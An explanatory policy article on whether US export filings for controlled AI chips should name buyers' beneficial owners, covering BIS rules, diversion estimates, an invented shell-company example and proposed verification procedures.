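# Beneficial ownership disclosure for buyers of controlled AI chips

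## What export filings say about who owns a buyer

Beneficial ownership disclosure means telling a government which natural persons ultimately own or control a company, even if the shares are in someone else's name. For AI chips, it would add those persons' names to the documents that sellers already file when they export a controlled chip or transfer it to another party abroad. These documents identify the buyer as a company with a street address and mostly omit who owns or controls it.

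The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, runs the controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A controlled AI chip is an advanced processor, or a server containing one, that needs a US export licence for some destinations, users or uses. The EAR still apply after a chip leaves the United States, so a Malaysian company can break US law by selling an American chip to a third country (a re-export) or to another company in Malaysia (an in-country transfer). Diversion means sending controlled goods to a user, use or place that the rules forbid. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, draws on indictments and press investigations in which companies outside China, some in Southeast Asia, allegedly bought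 chips that went on to Chinese users.

### The sales chain

A server with Nvidia chips can reach a Malaysian data centre by several routes. Nvidia designs the chips, and a server builder such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo puts them into a machine. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that some customers buy from Nvidia itself, some from the server builder, and others through a distributor and a reseller. The few large distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, rarely sell to end customers. The resellers below them are smaller firms scattered around the world.

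If the server takes the longest route, each seller along it makes its own know-your-customer checks to find out who the customer is and what the goods are for. According to Avellar and Grunewald, these checks mostly involve collecting documents: the business name, address, date of incorporation, declared affiliations and financial statements. Some sellers also compare the answers with a local company register. Each seller keeps the results in its own files.

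The government usually gets its first record of a sale when the server is about to leave the United States. The exporter or its freight forwarder must file an electronic export declaration through the Automated Export System before the server leaves. BIS, the Census Bureau and the customs service can read the declaration, but it is not public. If the sale needs a licence, the exporter must first apply to BIS on a form that names more of the parties.

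There are fewer records after that. The Automated Export System collects declarations on goods leaving US territory, according to *§ 30.1 Purpose and definitions* in the eCFR, the online edition of the US federal regulations. Nobody files a new declaration there when the reseller in Malaysia sells the server to a firm nearby, or when a builder assembles a server in Taiwan and ships it straight to Malaysia. If the later sale needs a licence, someone must apply for one. Otherwise, the only record of the new buyer may be the reseller's own.

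Nvidia and the server builders are liable for what happens after a resale only if they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert the chips. Under BIS guidance, a seller must look into warning signs in a transaction and may not shield itself from inconvenient facts. The foreign reseller is also liable and is the firm most likely to know who the final user is, but BIS may need a foreign government's cooperation to inspect its records.

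### Owners, parents and fronts

An invented buyer helps to keep the terms apart. Kelapa Servers is the Malaysian company that orders the machine.

```
Mr Hu               provides the money and gives the orders
  |  private agreement
Ms Ong              registered holder of all the shares
  |  100%
Pelican Holdings    offshore company, no staff, no office
  |  100%
Kelapa Servers      Malaysian company, orders the server
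  :  undisclosed contract, no shares
Data-centre firm    in China, will use the server
```

A company's legal owner is whoever appears as the holder of its shares. Pelican is the legal owner of Kelapa, and Ms Ong is the legal owner of Pelican. Ms Ong is also a nominee, a person or firm that holds shares or a directorship on another's behalf. The beneficial owner of both companies is Mr Hu. (Mr Hu has all the shares, so this case doesn't raise the question of how large a stake should count.) The ultimate parent is the company at the top of the corporate group, in this case Pelican. Because a parent is never a natural person, an exporter can truthfully report Kelapa's ultimate parent without naming Ms Ong or Mr Hu.

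Pelican is a shell company, meaning it has little or no business, staff or premises of its own. Kelapa may not be one. It could have engineers, a warehouse and honest customers and still be a front company, because it buys this server in its own name for someone who stays hidden. As the dotted line at the bottom of the chart indicates, the Chinese firm holds no shares in Kelapa or Pelican, so a complete and accurate list of Kelapa's owners would include Mr Hu but not the user.

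### The existing papers, field by field

Three US documents could contain information about Kelapa. The table lists their standard fields as they stood before BIS issued a new chip rule in November 2026.

| | Export declaration | Licence application | Statement by consignee and purchaser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchaser | No separate field | Yes | Yes |
| Ultimate consignee | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| End user, if different | No separate field | Yes | No separate field |
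| Ultimate parent | No | No | No |
| Natural persons | Contacts on the US side | Applicant's contact and signatory | Officials who sign for the foreign companies |
| Beneficial owner | No | No | No |

The eCFR's *§ 30.6 Electronic Export Information data elements* lists every field in the export declaration. The exporter gives its own name, address and tax number, then the name and address of the ultimate consignee. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Who Is the Ultimate Consignee?* (2023) defines the ultimate consignee as the party abroad that "actually receives the export shipment", which may or may not be the end user. If the foreign buyer is a reseller and the exporter does not know who the end user is, the exporter correctly lists the reseller as ultimate consignee. The exporter also marks the consignee as a direct consumer, a government entity, a reseller or "other/unknown".

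Two fields touch on ownership. One is a yes-or-no indicator of whether the US seller or the consignee owns 10 percent or more of the other, directly or indirectly. It covers only the tie between those two companies, so the correct answer for Kelapa would be "no", whoever Mr Hu is. The other is the "government entity" category, which includes companies that a government owns or controls but does not identify the government.

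The filing also has a field for the country of ultimate destination. The instructions urge filers to take special care before entering any of eight places through which US goods often pass on their way elsewhere. These include Singapore, Hong Kong and the United Arab Emirates, but not Malaysia.

The licence application identifies the parties to a transaction but has no block for a parent or an owner. Under the June 2026 text of the eCFR's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 748*, the applicant enters the purchaser in Block 16, any intermediate consignee in Block 17, the ultimate consignee in Block 18 and the end user, if different, in Block 19, with a full street address for each. The applicant must also describe the intended use, and BIS does not accept answers as vague as "research". For a re-export, there is a further block for the original consignee.

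The more general duty in BIS's *Part 748* to disclose "all parties to a transaction" does not fill the gap, because it defines those parties as the ones who apply for the licence, or who buy, forward, receive or use the goods. A shareholder of the purchaser is not among them. An applicant in doubt can add names in Block 24, and BIS can demand further information in any individual case. BIS can therefore already ask who owns Kelapa, but it has no standing requirement that would get it the answer without someone first becoming suspicious.

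For AI chips there are extra requirements, which an unofficial copy of the rules, CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748*, sets out as of August 2026. The applicant must attach a purchase order or an equivalent contract, and BIS generally limits the licensed quantity to the amount ordered. Two other paragraphs come nearer to ownership:

- One applies when companies on certain US restricted lists own half or more of a foreign party, or own some of it and the exporter cannot work out how much. The best known of these is the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign parties to which specified exports need a licence. In the first case the applicant would name the listed owners, give their percentages and explain how it arrived at them. Nobody has to do so at present. BIS suspended the rule in November 2025, and in BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*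 (2026) it prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. Even in force, the paragraph would not reach an owner who is on no list.
- The other covers some less powerful AI chips bound for China or Macau. An applicant seeking case-by-case review must list the customers who will use the chips remotely if they, or their ultimate parents, are based in any of eight places, including China and Russia. The parent's location decides which customers go on the list, and the people who own them do not appear.

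BIS's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, amends this part of the regulations. Under the rule, much depends on where a company's ultimate parent has its headquarters, and exports to Malaysia and four other countries face a new licence requirement. Before that requirement, sellers probably filed only the declaration, out of the three papers, for most shipments to Malaysian buyers.

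The foreign companies themselves make the **statement by ultimate consignee and purchaser**, on letterhead or on Form BIS-711. Outside China, the eCFR's *§ 748.11 Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser* routinely requires it only for certain major military equipment, though BIS may require it for any application. A Malaysian order for AI servers would therefore need one only if BIS asked. China has a separate end-user statement, which applicants need for any computer that requires a licence.

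BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 748* lists the contents. The consignee states what it will do with the goods, what kind of business it is in and how it is related to the applicant. The letterhead version also includes a promise not to resell the goods against the rules and a warning that concealing a material fact may lead to a fine or prison. A "responsible official" signs for each company, and must know the facts and have both the authority to bind the company and the power to control how the goods are used. Of all the standard fields in the three papers, this one comes closest to naming a person on the buyer's side who controls the chips. But the official's power comes from a job rather than from owning shares, so Kelapa's managing director would sign and Mr Hu's name need not appear.

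### The scale of diversion

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, so a faster chip counts as more than one. The median would be roughly a third of China's total computing capacity at the time.

No one can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI estimated the number from both ends of the trade. On the export side, it compiled a database of alleged diversions from 2024 and 2025 totaling about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, then increased it to account for undetected smuggling. The second adjustment matters most and has the least evidence behind it. Epoch AI assumed that about a quarter of diversion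 is detected, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. It gives the plausible range as 10 to 80 percent in its main text and 10 to 60 percent in a footnote. The resulting median estimate is about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

On the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of grey-market sellers by the number of chips each might sell in a year. For 2024 it assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. After allowing for chips that bypass such sellers, it reached a median of about 700,000 chips. Epoch AI then ran simulations that repeatedly drew random values for each uncertain quantity, and averaged the two sets of results with more weight on the export side. As it points out, this averaging narrows the range and raises the median, so some of the apparent precision comes from the averaging.

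The export side also relies heavily on two cases. The indictment of people connected with Super Micro and the press reports about Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, account for nearly nine-tenths of the database. Neither set of allegations had been through a trial when Epoch AI wrote.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, similar to Epoch AI's estimate of 169,000 for that year. The two estimates are not fully independent, because Epoch AI took its grey-market method from CNAS. Trade statistics offer a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

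These figures cover chips that physically entered China, but not chips elsewhere that Chinese customers use over the internet. The known diversion cases all went through middlemen. A middleman can be the Chinese user's own shell company or an unrelated trader working for a fee, and an honest ownership filing would expose the user only in the first case. Epoch AI does not break down the smuggling between the two.

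### The question and three positions

The dispute is over whether transfer filings should name the buyer's beneficial owners. A transfer filing is any record that someone gives a government when controlled chips leave a country or change hands within one. In mid-2026, the standard US forms did not require these names. Avellar and Grunewald propose a similar rule for high-risk sales. The exporter would collect the names and shareholdings of beneficial owners, then attest to BIS that it had verified them. The Chip Security Act, a bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026, would instead require a means of verifying where exported chips are.

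Some people think a filing need only show where the buyer's ultimate parent is based, because the controls are about countries. Others think it should name the natural persons who own or control the buyer, because a parent company can itself hide who they are. A third group expects smugglers to put a harmless name in any ownership field, and would spend the effort on inspections, location checks and closer scrutiny of sellers.

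## The case for asking only where the parent company is based

US policy depends mostly on where a buyer's parent company is based. An exporter needs a licence to send a controlled AI chip to any company that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargoed countries, which BIS lists as Country Group D:5, include China, and BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China. The rule applies wherever the buyer itself is, so an exporter needs a licence to supply a Chinese internet group's subsidiary in Malaysia, even if the chips never go to China.

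### Reasons for stopping at the parent

One argument for the test is that it fits the purpose of the controls, which BIS says is to keep companies headquartered in countries of concern from training advanced AI models on American chips. Companies, not individual shareholders, train such models. A Chinese citizen who owns a hosting business in Singapore may have no Chinese customers, while a business with only Singaporean shareholders may rent every server to a laboratory in Beijing. Under the headquarters test, an owner's Chinese citizenship does not by itself create a need for a licence, so an exporter who learned the owner's name would often have no rule to apply to it.

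The test is also easier to use. A large company says publicly where its headquarters are, and sellers already ask customers about their affiliations. Finding the people behind a company can be much harder. BIS conceded this when it wrote the Affiliates Rule, a suspended measure on companies at least half owned by listed parties. Kharon, a company that sells ownership data, quotes BIS's warning about "opaque ownership structures and limited access to accurate ownership data". The law firm Paul, Weiss advised clients in *New Commerce Rule Applies Entity List and Other Restrictions* that checking customers' names against a list would no longer be enough, and that they might have to trace direct and indirect stakes in every reseller, distributor, financier and end user. BIS acknowledged that the government's own screening tool was inadequate for this.

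Those difficulties concern adding up percentages held by listed parties, which is more work than naming the one company at the top of a group. But the headquarters test also requires tracing ownership. To find the ultimate parent of Kelapa Servers, the invented Malaysian buyer, an exporter has to follow the shares up to Pelican Holdings. The exporter can skip only the last step, to the nominee Ms Ong and to Mr Hu, who gives the orders. Skipping it saves real work, since their private agreement may not appear in any public record, but it also means the exporter doesn't learn who controls the buyer.

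It is also hard to say where Pelican is headquartered, because it has no staff and no office. If its headquarters are at its registered address, they are offshore and Kelapa passes the test. If they are wherever the company is run, and Mr Hu runs it from Shanghai, Kelapa arguably fails. BIS's guidance on the test, issued in May 2026, defines neither "headquartered" nor "ultimate parent company". The missing definitions hardly matter for a well-known group such as Tencent, but they could determine whether a small private buyer passes.

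### What the May 2026 guidance changed

The headquarters test dates from BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023. In that version, a seller needed a licence if it had "knowledge" that the chips were for a company that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in China or another listed place.

In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set out a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The rule also moved the headquarters test for the more powerful chips into the new worldwide requirement. Four months later, under the Trump administration, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Exporters then had reason to wonder whether the headquarters test had lapsed too, since it was now part of that requirement.

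BIS answered on 31 May 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), that the test had remained law since November 2023. Because the test was older than the AI Diffusion Rule, the promise not to enforce that rule covered only sales to companies with no headquarters or parent in China, any other embargoed country or Macau. An exporter therefore needed a licence to supply a Chinese group's subsidiary anywhere outside the United States, unless one of a few exceptions applied.

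BIS says the guidance changed nothing. A spokesperson quoted by Tolomia (2026) said it clarified requirements "in place since 2023". The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), agreed that the original requirement remained in force, but said the rollback of the AI Diffusion Rule had created an ambiguity. Chris McGuire, a critic cited in Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole*, said BIS had made the guidance necessary by deciding not to enforce certain controls.

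The dispute matters because Chinese subsidiaries may have bought chips openly in the meantime. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that the best American chips might have been reaching them in unknown numbers for almost a year. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that Trump administration officials disputed that there had ever been a gap. Tech Times puts the possible gap at 18 months, but BIS announced its non-enforcement policy only a year before the guidance, so NTD's figure fits the dates better.

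If subsidiaries did buy openly, the episode supports the headquarters test in one respect, because enforcing the test closes off a cheap and convenient way to buy chips. The episode does not show how much computing power Chinese groups would lose, since some could use front companies instead.

The risk for sellers did change between 2023 and 2026, whatever BIS's view of the guidance itself. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* explains that the provision now containing the test for the more powerful chips imposes strict liability. BIS no longer has to show that the seller knew about a Chinese parent, so an exporter that believed a customer's false answer could still have broken the law. This gives exporters a strong reason to check. It is also an argument for a simple test, because it would be harsh to penalise a company for missing an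 owner that no ordinary enquiry could reveal. However, a test based only on the parent company would be just as harsh on an exporter whose customer had a well-hidden parent.

Under the guidance, genuine data centre operators that otherwise followed the rules could keep using and servicing the chips they had, until further notice. Hogan Lovells takes this to mean that such use would not breach the general ban on dealing in illegally exported goods.

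### The November 2026 rule

BIS added two further licence requirements in the interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS may still revise the rule.

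Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the buyer is. BIS chose these countries because it sees a higher than normal risk of diversion there, and the Commerce Secretary can add others. The requirement also covers re-exports to the five countries and transfers within them, so Kelapa would need a licence to sell its server to a firm nearby. A lawful resale in Malaysia would therefore leave a record with BIS, although the application form in use before the rule had no block for naming an owner.

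BIS also warned that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion. They could face import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower standing in the US export control system. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, replied that his government lacked the records to help. Malaysia has asked Washington for the names of the companies importing Nvidia's chips, The News International reported on 1 December (*Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list*, 2026).

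No licence is needed under the five-country requirement if the chips are for a company that is headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is, provided that a report is made. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the exporter, re-exporter or transferor makes the report, meaning whichever company is sending or handing over the chips.

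BIS's summary of the rule refers only to "certain reporting requirements". It does not list what the report must contain or mention naming an owner, and the exemption it describes depends on where the headquarters are, regardless of who owns the company. The report's contents matter more than those of a licence application, because BIS can ask who owns the buyer before it decides on a licence. The exemption removes that decision, so the report may be the main information BIS receives about the buyer. If it contains only a company name and headquarters location, BIS would have to learn about the owners in some other way.

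The other new requirement concerns chips that Chinese companies use over the internet. BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that the EAR did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, as the law firm Wiley Rein recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore rent out chips to a Chinese company that would have needed a licence to buy them.

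A seller now needs a licence, anywhere in the world, if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies with Chinese headquarters or a Chinese ultimate parent. BIS sets the threshold at 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores roughly 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers.

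The total applies to a single data centre or to a group of linked ones that share resources and balance their work as one. Under that wording, an operator could rent 700 H100s to Chinese customers at each of several unlinked sites and remain below the threshold at every site. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to assess whether BIS might add the sites' computing together, and to consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest.

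The requirement continues after delivery. If a data centre later provides more than the threshold to Chinese companies, its owner or operator must get a licence at that point, even if it had no part in the original sale. Operators that were already above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to get a licence or face future export restrictions. BIS reviews applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops or posts on social media. The requirement has no minimum for American content, so a foreign-made server can need a licence because of the US chips inside it.

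BIS expects data centres, foreign chip foundries and chip exporters to comply with the data-centre requirement by carrying out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in China, the other embargoed countries or Macau. The EAR use "person" for individuals as well as companies, so these checks go further than the headquarters test. An individual owner in Shanghai is not a Chinese parent company, but an exporter that finds one has reason to ask who the data centre's computing is really for, and the answer may give it the "knowledge" that makes a licence necessary.

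Exporters already have to investigate ownership in some transactions, so the current test based on headquarters is less simple, and saves them less effort, than the best argument for it implies. The remaining dispute is whether exporters should have to report to BIS the owners they find.

### Three buyers

The effect of the rules depends on both the buyer and the destination. Three buyers might want the same powerful chips: a Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese group, a Singapore company owned by one Chinese citizen, and a US company owned by several. Only the first has a parent company. None would provide Chinese companies with enough computing to reach the data-centre threshold.

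| Buyer | Chips going to Japan | Chips going to Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary of a Chinese group | Licence | Licence |
| Singapore company, Chinese individual owner | No licence | Licence |
| US company, Chinese individual owners | No licence | No licence if the sender reports |

The headquarters test works best for a subsidiary. The Chinese group holds the shares, so the exporter can trace them to a parent with a known headquarters. The test still works if the group puts three holding companies in between or moves the subsidiary from Malaysia to Japan. But if the group controls Kelapa through an undisclosed contract instead of buying its shares, it is not Kelapa's parent and the test does not apply.

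The Singapore company passes because it is the top company in its own chain and its headquarters are in Singapore. BIS could try to argue that the real headquarters are in China if the owner runs everything from there, but the owner's citizenship alone would not be enough. For chips going to Malaysia or Singapore, the five-country requirement makes up for much of this, because the exporter has to apply for a licence and BIS can ask about the owner. But the same company could take delivery in Japan without either requirement applying.

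If the Singapore company rents its chips to others, the data-centre requirement depends on where those customers have their headquarters, not on the owner's citizenship. This is consistent with the aim of restricting Chinese companies, and it may well be the right result for an honest hosting business. But if the business hides its customers, the exporter must discover them before it has the knowledge that triggers the requirement.

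The US company is the most awkward case for the policy. Because it is headquartered in the United States, the sender can use the exemption for Malaysia even if every shareholder is a Chinese citizen living in China. If the company ships servers to its own site in Malaysia, it is also the exporter and would make the report about itself. The outcome would change if a Chinese parent company owned it instead of individual shareholders. The US headquarters would still satisfy the terms of the exemption, but the exemption removes only the five-country requirement. The older headquarters test would still apply because of the Chinese parent.

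Another US agency uses a different test for which companies are American. Newsroom America's *CBP to Require CTPAT Validation for Foreign Importers of Record* (2026) describes a customs rule, due to apply from January 2027, under which US citizens or permanent residents must generally be the beneficial owners of at least 51 percent of a US importer. A company can also qualify by directly owning significant, unencumbered property in the United States. Customs brokers will have to check records such as corporate charters and financial statements, and keep them for five years. The US company in the example would fail the customs rule's ownership test but still count as American for the chip exemption.

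The customs rule covers goods entering the United States, where a broker works directly for the importer and can refuse to file without the importer's records. An exporter has less leverage over a reseller's customer in Malaysia. The comparison still weakens the claim that checking owners is too difficult for American companies seeking an exemption, because those companies are in the United States, they benefit from the exemption, and someone already has to report the sale.

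In announcing the November rule, BIS discussed remote access and bringing cloud computing into line with the controls on physical shipments. It did not address the gap for companies whose Chinese owners are individuals. A defender of the policy could reply that licences in the five countries and exporters' own due diligence will expose many of the buyers that pass the headquarters test, and that BIS can restrict the others by name.

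BIS did the latter within a week of the rule taking effect. On 23 November it added seven companies from Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List, three of them with Megaspeed in their names, as 日本時事新聞's *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに* (2026) reported. A listing can stop sales to a company regardless of its parent or owners, and BIS does not have to prove where the company is headquartered. But BIS first has to identify the company as a risk, and by then the company may already have its chips. The owner can then set up another company under a new name, and an exporter that has recorded only where each company is headquartered may be unable to connect the two.

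## The case for naming the people who own the buyer

Many sellers should already have the owners' names. Crowell & Moring advises them to do "ultimate beneficial ownership analysis" across their whole customer base just to apply the headquarters test. The argument for disclosure is that sellers should send the names to BIS, which can compare owners across buyers.

### Checking the owner before the sale

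A seller that screens only companies will check the US restricted lists for Kelapa Servers and Pelican Holdings. It may well find nothing, since both could be a few months old. Mr Hu has a longer history, and he could be on a list himself or have run an earlier company that BIS listed. A seller that has his name can find this out before shipping the server. BIS could also check his name against records that no seller has, such as refused licence applications and open investigations.

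A match would give the seller a reason to investigate, but it would not always stop the sale. While BIS keeps the Affiliates Rule suspended, the Entity List restrictions on owners do not automatically apply to a company they own. If Mr Hu is a private businessman with no record, screening will not produce a match.

### Five orders, one owner

Screening also treats each buyer separately, so a smuggler can make a large purchase look harmless by splitting it among several companies. Suppose Mr Hu wants 1,000 Nvidia H100s. He sets up four more companies like Kelapa, each with its own offshore parent, and has each of the five order from a different seller.

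| Buyer (all invented) | Country | Seller | H100s | Beneficial owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelapa Servers | Malaysia | A | 200 | Mr Hu |
| Merbau Racks | Malaysia | B | 200 | Mr Hu |
| Nanas Hosting | Indonesia | C | 200 | Mr Hu |
| Selasih Compute | Singapore | D | 200 | Mr Hu |
| Chaba Data | Thailand | E | 200 | Mr Hu |

Without the last column, these look like five unrelated orders of moderate size, but the column shows that they are a single order of 1,000 chips. The difference matters under the current rules. Two hundred H100s have about a quarter of the processing power at which the new data-centre requirement begins, while 1,000 exceed that threshold if they all end up in one data centre serving Chinese companies.

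No seller could discover the connection, because each has only one of the five files. BIS could discover it if the five licence applications named the owner. If Mr Hu had chosen Japan, BIS might have only export declarations to work from.

There is some evidence that smugglers work this way. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), the CNAS paper that is the source of the estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips, draws on journalists' interviews with chip sellers in China. Most of the sellers said they worked with several distributors and used shell companies overseas. The interviews fit the example, but they don't establish that one person owned several of the shells.

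Linking has practical difficulties too. Many people share a Chinese name, and sellers may spell the same name differently in Latin letters, so BIS would need a date of birth or passport number to be sure of a match. Some matches would be innocent, because an investor can own five honest hosting companies and a professional nominee firm may hold shares in hundreds of unrelated companies. BIS would also see the pattern only as the filings came in. By the time the fifth arrived, Mr Hu might already have 800 chips, although BIS could still refuse the last order and inspect the other four buyers.

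A false filing doesn't necessarily defeat the method. If all five companies name Ms Ong, the nominee, as their owner, BIS still finds the link. To hide the link, Mr Hu needs a different nominee for each company.

### Making a false answer punishable

Mr Hu can currently buy a server without anyone lying about him, because no standard form includes a question about who owns Kelapa. If the chips are later found in China, prosecutors have to prove that a particular person knew where the chips were going.

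The law gives sellers little reason to find out who owns a buyer. Grunewald and Fist point out that exporters face criminal penalties only for wilful violations. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving knowledge, but it is reportedly reluctant to do so. They conclude that companies have an incentive to do only the checking needed to stay out of legal trouble.

An ownership field would create another possible offence, sometimes one that is easier to prove. If Kelapa declares that Ms Ong is its beneficial owner, prosecutors could use her private agreement with Mr Hu and his payments to her to show that the declaration is false, without tracing any chips. They would still have to show that whoever signed it knew about Mr Hu, and the agreement may be in Shanghai, where it could be hard to obtain.

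A seller that tells BIS it has verified a buyer's owners can no longer plead ignorance if it never checked. But if Kelapa deceived a careful seller, the seller's statement may be honest. The buyer would therefore also have to sign a statement, making it answerable for the facts about its ownership.

Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS can impose civil penalties on foreigners by itself, whereas a criminal case needs the Justice Department to indict and extradite them. Ms Ong, in Malaysia, would have more to fear from an indictment than Mr Hu, if he stays in China.

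### The price of a nominee

Ms Ong might be an accountant, or a cousin, who takes a fee to hold some shares and never hears about the server. With disclosure, her name would go to a US enforcement agency as the owner of a company that buys controlled chips, and a false statement could expose her to prosecution. Some nominees would refuse, and others would ask for a higher fee. Mr Hu needs five such nominees if he wants his companies to look unrelated, and each is one more person who could talk to an investigator.

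He may be able to afford it. Grunewald and Fist describe a reported case in which a smuggler handled a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s, or $50,000 per chip. At that price Mr Hu's five orders come to $50 million, which leaves room for generous fees. He could also pick nominees who do not understand what they are signing. Avellar and Grunewald argue that a verification check can be useful even if smugglers can evade it, provided that evasion becomes more costly. The nearest evidence on whether nominees would be put off is US experience with ownership reporting.

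### Avellar and Grunewald's procedure

The most detailed proposal for chips, from Avellar and Grunewald, would make the seller responsible for the checks. They prefer checks that private companies can carry out because BIS has a small budget and outdated technology. Their definition of "exporter" includes companies that re-export chips or sell them within a country, so a Malaysian reseller would have the same duties towards Kelapa as a server builder in California.

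The full enquiry is only for sales that BIS defines as high-risk. Avellar and Grunewald would base the definition on the warning signs in BIS's existing guidance, such as an order that does not fit the customer's business. For a sale of this kind the seller begins by collecting:

- the buyer's full legal name, registration number and address
- its parent companies, subsidiaries and beneficial owners, with the percentage each shareholder has
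- the names of its directors, top executives and significant shareholders
- the intended use of the chips and the addresses where they will run
- certifications, including assurances that the chips are not for military use or weapons of mass destruction.

The seller then screens the customer against the Entity List, the Treasury Department's sanctions lists and three other BIS lists. These three cover people who have lost their export privileges, parties whose legitimacy BIS could not confirm, and military end users. Because the work is slow, Avellar and Grunewald suggest using commercial software that searches company records for hidden ties. They warn that software with incomplete or old data may miss a sophisticated buyer, and that BIS may eventually have to accredit the software.

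The seller then attests to BIS on a standard form that it screened the customer against all the lists, verified the beneficial ownership, and either found no warning signs or resolved and documented them. It uploads the form and the supporting material to an online platform, which BIS would have to build. Avellar and Grunewald don't say how much proof a seller needs before it can call ownership "verified". This matters because a seller could take the word to mean getting a copy of a share register, which for Kelapa would name only Ms Ong.

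The seller also wants to make the sale, so the proposal adds an independent audit. BIS-accredited auditors would confirm that sellers checked customers properly and did not avoid learning inconvenient facts. No accreditation system exists yet. The auditors, or accredited software, would produce reports in a standard machine-readable format covering the customer's identity, its beneficial owners, who controls it, where and how it will use the chips, the screening results, any warning signs and an overall risk rating. BIS's platform would compare the reports with licences, export declarations, invoices and counts of serial numbers, and flag any customer whose report was missing or did not match. BIS staff would read all high-risk reports and decide whether to act. Avellar and Grunewald rate both the seller's checks and the audits as moderately effective.

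This procedure could easily miss Mr Hu's five companies. An order for 200 chips from a hosting company may show no warning signs, and then nobody collects the owner's name. For the audits, Avellar and Grunewald suggest a reporting trigger based on how many chips a customer buys in 12 months. If BIS set it at 500, each of the five would stay far below it. Counting chips by owner instead of by company would solve the problem, but BIS can do that only if it already knows who owns the small buyers.

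Linking therefore also needs some ownership information about ordinary sales. One solution would be to require a short declaration for every sale and the full enquiry only for risky ones. Avellar and Grunewald do not propose this, and the automatic checks they describe do not look for owners who appear in several reports, although their standard format would make such a search simple. The short declaration could go in a notice that Grunewald and Fist recommended in 2025. Sellers would send this notice to BIS whenever a controlled chip was exported, re-exported or sold to a new owner, and BIS could require it under its existing powers.

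### What chip fabricators already report

BIS has already asked for ownership checks in one part of the chip trade, the foundries that manufacture chips other companies design. A restricted Chinese company could hide behind a design firm elsewhere, which would place the order and understate how powerful the chip was. BIS said in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that it had seen "persistent efforts to evade" its controls through intermediaries and shell companies.

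BIS responded by presuming that logic chips made with advanced processes are controlled AI chips, unless the fabricator can rely on one of several exceptions. One exception covers designers that BIS has approved by name, initially 33 companies including Nvidia and Apple. Another covers "authorized" designers, which must have their headquarters in Taiwan or certain other places and no ultimate parent based in China, another embargoed country or Macau. They must also give the fabricator information about themselves for it to pass on to BIS.

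Every quarter, under BIS's *Part 743*, the fabricator reports the designer's name, address and contact, which controlled chips it sold to the designer and how many, and its own answers to 21 yes-or-no questions. Most of the questions concern ordinary warning signs, such as a missing website or a customer that overpays. Two concern ownership. The fabricator must state whether any company in the designer's corporate hierarchy has its headquarters in China, another embargoed country or Macau, and whether any is on a US restricted list. BIS includes the "ultimate beneficial owner" in that hierarchy. Another question is whether the designer's senior managers or technical leaders overlap with a listed organisation. If the fabricator answers "yes" to any question and cannot explain the answer, it must investigate further before going ahead.

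The fabricator has to look for the owner but does not have to name one. BIS learns nothing about who the owner is from a truthful "no", and could not tell from the forms if the same person owned five design firms. The questions are also awkwardly worded for owners who are natural persons, since they ask about companies and their headquarters.

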